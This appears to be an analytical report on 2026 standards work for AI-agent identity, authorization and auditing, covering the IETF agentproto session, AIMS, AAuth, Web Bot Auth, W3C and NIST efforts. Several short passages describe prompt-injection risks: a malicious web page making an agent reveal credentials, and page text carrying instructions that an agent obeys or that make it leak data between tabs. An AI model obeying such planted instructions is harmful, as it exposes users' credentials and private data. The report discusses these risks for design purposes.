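Attendees wanted a working group but disliked the proposed charter scope. If the same 210 or so people answered both questions, at least 68 of them wanted the group but rejected the scope. Their complaints differed. Pamela Dingle thought the charter might be missing revocation, because sessions are easy to start but hard to cancel, while Stephen Farrell wanted a smaller scope.

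The last question, which the chairs added during the session, got only 110 answers. Some engineers may not have answered because they cannot commit their employers to building anything. Even so, more than three times as many people offered to write or review drafts as to implement them, and OSI showed that a protocol can have many authors and still not be widely adopted.

These figures give the press something to report, which humming would not have done, but they are not votes. The chairs use them to judge how much support there is in the room and then have to confirm any consensus on a mailing list. Only the steering group can approve a charter. *IETF Bets on Agent Interoperability* (Hayes, 2026) nevertheless states that the working group "was chartered with strong consensus".

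### Objections and replies

A trust boundary is the point where a message leaves one party's systems and enters another's. The Lisbon traveller's request might cross from her agent's maker to the hotel, and from there to a payment agent. Eliot Lear asked what the trust boundary in the proposal was. Brian Carpenter said that crossing one makes everything harder, and George Fletcher agreed but wanted the charter to require it. Nobody offered a full rule for what may cross, but Justin Richer suggested the principle that no part of the system should know everything or hold all the rights. A payment agent would then see the price of the room but not the traveller's calendar.

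Farrell worried most about authorization. He said that the information agents would have to pass along is very complicated, and that nobody had shown it can be handled safely. He proposed waiting until someone outside the IETF had a working example. Suresh Krishnan of Cisco answered that the OAuth group would deal with authorization, which is a sensible way to divide the work but doesn't show that the problem can be solved. In the chat, Kathleen Moriarty asked whether anyone from the OAuth community was there, since people had already found that OAuth did not fit. Cullen Jennings, also of Cisco, conceded that some uses may be impossible to secure with current methods. He took this as a reason to do the work at the IETF, where reviewers are strict about security.

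Santosh Pallagatti asked why the people behind MCP and A2A would rebuild their protocols on a new layer when both already work at scale. Another participant pointed out that the next version of MCP would drop sessions, which the supporters were proposing to standardise, so that servers would not need to remember anything between requests. But Jonathan Rosenberg thought MCP's difficulties with sessions showed the need for a separate protocol. Dapeng Liu of Alibaba reported that someone from MCP had submitted a change to the draft charter. Brian Trammell suggested the much smaller job of defining a shared label for related messages that A2A and others could adopt.

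Trammell's suggestion seems the most promising of these. OpenAI had little to replace when it adopted MCP, but a hotel with a working MCP server gains nothing from a new layer until popular agents require it. The session request, in the IETF's *Agent Communication Protocols*, relied on people who take part in both projects to keep them coordinated. This overlap helps engineers learn what the other side is doing, but gives MCP's maintainers no reason to follow the IETF's text.

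### What followed, up to November

The responsible area director promised a new mailing list, and the chairs invited changes to the charter. The next full meeting, IETF 127, took place in San Francisco from 14 to 20 November. An IETF agenda from that week lists agentproto as related work, but this does not show whether the steering group had approved a charter by then.

The groups that agentproto had left permissions to were busier. The OAuth group held a series of online meetings in September and planned more for October. Flanagan (2026), in *OAuth Is Asking What Authorization Needs to Become*, describes them as an examination of whether old assumptions still hold when software acts with less human involvement. At IETF 127 OAuth and WIMSE met jointly. By then the main proposals stood as follows:

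| Work | Authors' employers | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| AIMS | Defakto Security, AWS, Zscaler, Ping Identity, OpenAI, Okta | Draft adopted by the WIMSE group |
| AAuth (Hardt) | Hellō, an identity service | Individual draft, now an input to OpenID Foundation work |
| AAuth (Rosenberg and White) | Five9 and Bitwave | Individual draft that would extend OAuth |
| Web Bot Auth | Cloudflare and Google for the first drafts | Drafts in an IETF working group |

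### How a hotel could recognise the agent

The draft by Kasselman and colleagues, which would give each agent its own identifier, is now called the Agent Identity Management System (AIMS). In April, Otsuka and colleagues rated it a partial answer, with its security sections still to be written. Kasselman and colleagues revised it in July, and WIMSE had adopted it by 9 September, according to the IETF's record of the draft. The July version was intended as an Informational document, which would give advice on combining existing standards but would not be a standard itself.

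Kasselman and colleagues treat an agent as a "workload", like any other program running on a company's servers. When the maker starts the traveller's agent, a provisioning service checks which software is running and where. If the check passes, the service assigns the agent one identifier and a credential that ties the identifier to a secret key. The agent proves to each tool that it holds the key, and gets an OAuth token if it needs access to the traveller's account. These credentials must never reach the language model, because a malicious web page could cause it to reveal them.

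The credentials expire quickly, and the service can repeat its checks before renewing them. Kasselman and colleagues present this as an alternative to revocation, but this does little for the traveller if the hotel's own access token is still valid for an hour.

The method works best inside one company, which can decide what counts as an acceptable check. A hotel has to decide whose checks to trust, and a small one would probably leave that to its software supplier. Otsuka and colleagues also point out that such a credential authenticates the container and not its contents. It can prove that the expected program is calling, but that program may act differently from one day to the next, such as by booking a stay in May and then one in March.

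Web Bot Auth addresses the narrower problem of impostors. The bot signs its requests with a secret key, its operator publishes the matching public key, and the site uses that public key to check the signature. Only OpenAI could then sign as GPTBot. The signature doesn't show which traveller sent an agent or what she allowed it to do, and the hotel can still refuse the agent.

*What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* (Flanagan, 2026) reports that participants in the November joint session also discussed whether an OAuth client identifier names a piece of software or one running copy of it. If the traveller's agent starts a second agent to compare prices, the hotel might need to know that both belong to the same product, or that only one of them has malfunctioned.

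Flanagan doubts that everyone in a transaction needs these answers, and worries about what they would disclose. A person might use agents to manage an illness or to look for a new job without telling her employer. If several sites can link her agents to one another and to her, they can learn what she was trying to do as well as which pages she saw. AIMS, by contrast, preserves information about the user, uses it in access decisions and records it in audit logs. Both goals can be met if the hotel receives proof that someone authorised the booking while only the authorization server knows who. This would hide little from the hotel she books, because she has to give her name at the desk, but it would help far more with the dozens of hotels whose prices her agent only looked up.

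### Permission for a whole errand

An OAuth scope can allow an agent to make bookings, but it doesn't record that the traveller wanted three nights in Lisbon for at most 150 euros a night. Several engineers now want to attach the purpose, which they call a mission, to the permission. The July version of AIMS has a section on missions, and Dick Hardt, who edited OAuth 2.0, makes them part of AAuth. Hardt said in Vienna that the word "session" suggests two parties, whereas a mission can cover many interactions toward one goal.

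Ted Hardie warned in reply that designers should keep a token showing that a message belongs to a mission separate from a token that authorises an action. Otherwise, an agent used to find restaurants for the same trip could use the Lisbon mission token to charge the traveller's card. A mission also has to be precise enough for a computer to check. The booking system can compare a price with 150 euros, but it cannot determine whether a room is "somewhere quiet".

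The second AAuth shares only its name and field with the first. Flanagan (2026) wrote *Do We Need New Protocols, or Better Architecture?*, a guide to the proposals, partly because of the confusion between the two. Rosenberg and Pat White started with the case of a customer who reaches an agent by telephone or text message, where there is no browser to show a consent screen. The agent asks for identifying details in conversation and exchanges them for a token with narrow scopes. A language model may invent a detail, and an invented booking number could belong to another guest, so the design has to prevent such mistakes from leading to impersonation.

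The OpenID Foundation has worked longest on the part that involves asking the person again later. It maintains OpenID Connect, the login system built on OAuth. Companies pay to join and members vote on final specifications, but outsiders can contribute to working groups after signing an intellectual property agreement. The foundation's existing Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication method provides the kind of approval by phone that Kasselman and colleagues rely on. The foundation has also proposed tokens that let an agent act openly on the user's behalf instead of posing as the user.

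Otsuka and colleagues have understandable doubts about this method. If an agent ran ten errands a day and each needed six approvals, the traveller would get 60 requests a day, and by the afternoon she would be approving everything. This is a reason not to ask about every step, but the method is still usable for the few steps that cost money or cannot be undone. None of the groups has agreed which steps those are. AIMS leaves the choice to whoever runs the authorization server, and the agentproto slides propose a way to ask but don't specify when to use it.

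### Records that outlast the credentials

Naveed Ihsanullah raised a problem in Vienna caused by short-lived credentials. If the traveller finds out in June that her agent booked the wrong hotel in March, the session is long over and the credential expired within minutes. A log may still contain the agent's identifier, but the identifier is of little use unless somebody can say who was responsible for the agent at the time. Thomas Hardjono asked whether the framework would identify an agent's owner for purposes of legal liability, and said that the American Bar Association was interested.

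A session at IETF 127, AUDIT (Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability), took up this subject. Like agentproto in July, it was a preliminary discussion, and its agenda barred presentations of draft solutions. Rosenberg had five minutes to present the end user's case, and Nick Steele, the OpenAI engineer who co-wrote AIMS, had five minutes to discuss auditing audio and text. The agenda left half an hour for open discussion of the scope and charter.

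A record detailed enough to help settle a dispute would also reveal the traveller's plans. AUDIT's organisers put privacy on the agenda, along with the difference between logging and auditing. Who stores the record matters as much as its format, because a hotel that keeps the only copy has an advantage over the traveller if she complains.

### The W3C's paper on agents

Some of the same issues came up at the W3C in April, when a community group on digital credentials heard a presentation of MCPI, a proposed identity layer for MCP that covers delegation and accountability. The W3C's *[MINUTES] CCG Atlantic 2026-04-07* (2026) record that the group also banned bots from its mailing list.

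The organisation's staff set out a broader view in Le Hegaret's paper, finalised on 20 October. Le Hegaret writes that a year earlier people commonly expected agents to bypass browsers and use programming interfaces and MCP servers, but now considers it unlikely that MCP will ever reach as many services as the web does. Websites already exist, and browsers already handle logins, keep sites separate and let a person step in. If that is right, many hotels will serve agents through their ordinary booking pages and never set up an MCP server.

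This gives the W3C a reason to be involved, and its staff want AI companies and the web's other users to discuss the matter there. The prediction may still be right despite that interest, since all the major AI platforms now offer a browser or a way of using one, and Cloudflare saw daily requests from AI agents grow by more than 1,700% in the year to September.

Le Hegaret also explains why consent is difficult in a browser. Ordinary text on a page can contain instructions that an agent obeys, so an attacker no longer has to run any code. An agent may also share more than its user realises by reading information in one tab and typing it into another. This can undo the separation of data between sites that older protections relied on.

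The paper proposes requirements for agents, paired with requirements for their users. It also proposes actions for the W3C's security and privacy groups. These are early suggestions in a staff paper, and no working group has to act on them. Le Hegaret planned to present them to an interest group on 29 October, during the W3C's main annual event, and invited comments from members and the public.

### NIST as a convener

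NIST chose to encourage private standards and has not written its own protocol. *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation*, published in February 2026, commits NIST's AI centre, CAISI, to three lines of work. CAISI will help industry develop agent standards and support American leadership in international standards bodies, encourage open-source protocols, and fund or conduct research on agent security and identity.

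The NIST work closest to permissions is a concept paper from its cybersecurity centre on identity and authorization for software and AI agents. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) explains that the paper may lead to a demonstration project that applies existing access controls to agents inside companies. Comments were due on 2 April. Otsuka and colleagues, writing later that month, found five areas of focus in the paper but no guidance that an engineer could implement.

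A demonstration could still have influence, because it would give buyers a working arrangement to ask for. Pillsbury advises financial institutions to take part early, before NIST's work begins to influence purchasing rules and supervisors. That is good advice for a bank with a compliance department. But a voluntary document can also bind firms that did not help write it, since a small supplier may first hear of NIST's preferences when a customer puts them in a contract.

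NIST asked for views through a request for information on agent security and through listening sessions for finance, health care and education. The sessions did not cover retail or travel, although shopping and travel sites received more than half of the agent traffic that HUMAN Security measured in June. The initiative also aims at "cementing U.S. dominance at the technological frontier", so other governments would have reason to question whether the standards it promotes favour no country, as the WTO's principles require.

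### The ITU and Chinese companies

Agent standards are also under discussion at the ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, where governments have a formal role that they lack at the IETF. In Vienna, Arnaud Taddei urged the agentproto group to draw on the ITU's work and not to redefine identity when others were already doing so. The minutes record no decision on this.

Chinese companies are putting much of their effort into the IETF. Engineers from China Mobile, Huawei and Alibaba presented the case for agentproto. People from China Mobile and Alibaba Cloud also helped write the IETF draft *AI Agent Interoperable Protocol Framework (AIPF)* (2026), which describes how the layers of agent communication should fit together. It also covers chains of delegation, which core OAuth handles badly. If this work succeeds, Chinese agents might share a format with services in other countries,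 such as a hotel in Portugal.

They would still face different laws. Otsuka and colleagues note that China has required labels on AI-generated content since September 2025, and warn that an agent that meets the EU's transparency rules may break China's. A draft Chinese rule on "virtual humans" would also prohibit bypassing authentication. A shared protocol can carry the label each country requires if its designers leave room for one.

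### Who takes part

Eight people presented the case for agentproto, seven of them from companies that build or run networks. Three worked for Huawei or its Canadian arm, two for Cisco, and one each for Nokia, China Mobile and Alibaba. Perplexity, Anthropic and OpenAI had no presenters, though their products together produced 92% of agent web traffic on HUMAN Security's network in June. Their absence may help explain why so few people in the room offered to implement the result.

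AIMS is better placed because one of its authors works for OpenAI and the others work for cloud, identity and security companies whose customers already use the standards it combines. But these affiliations also narrow its outlook. All six employers sell or run the kind of system the draft describes. The draft treats an agent as a program on a company's servers that needs the right access at the right time, which suits a corporate customer better than someone booking a holiday.

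No presenter in July and no author in the table above works for a hotel, a consumer organisation or a group representing disabled users. Rosenberg spent a welcome five minutes on the end user in November, but also has a protocol to promote. The IETF's mailing lists are free to join. Engineers there do raise users' interests, as Flanagan did on privacy and Dingle on revocation, but they don't have to report back to anyone who uses an agent.

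The number of venues makes this worse. A consumer group would now have to watch eight of them to follow how agents will get and lose permission: OAuth, WIMSE, Web Bot Auth, agentproto and AUDIT at the IETF, plus the OpenID Foundation, the W3C and NIST. Cisco can send a different engineer to each, but a group with one technical employee has to guess which will matter. If it guesses wrong, it may arrive after other participants have settled who controls the approval screen.
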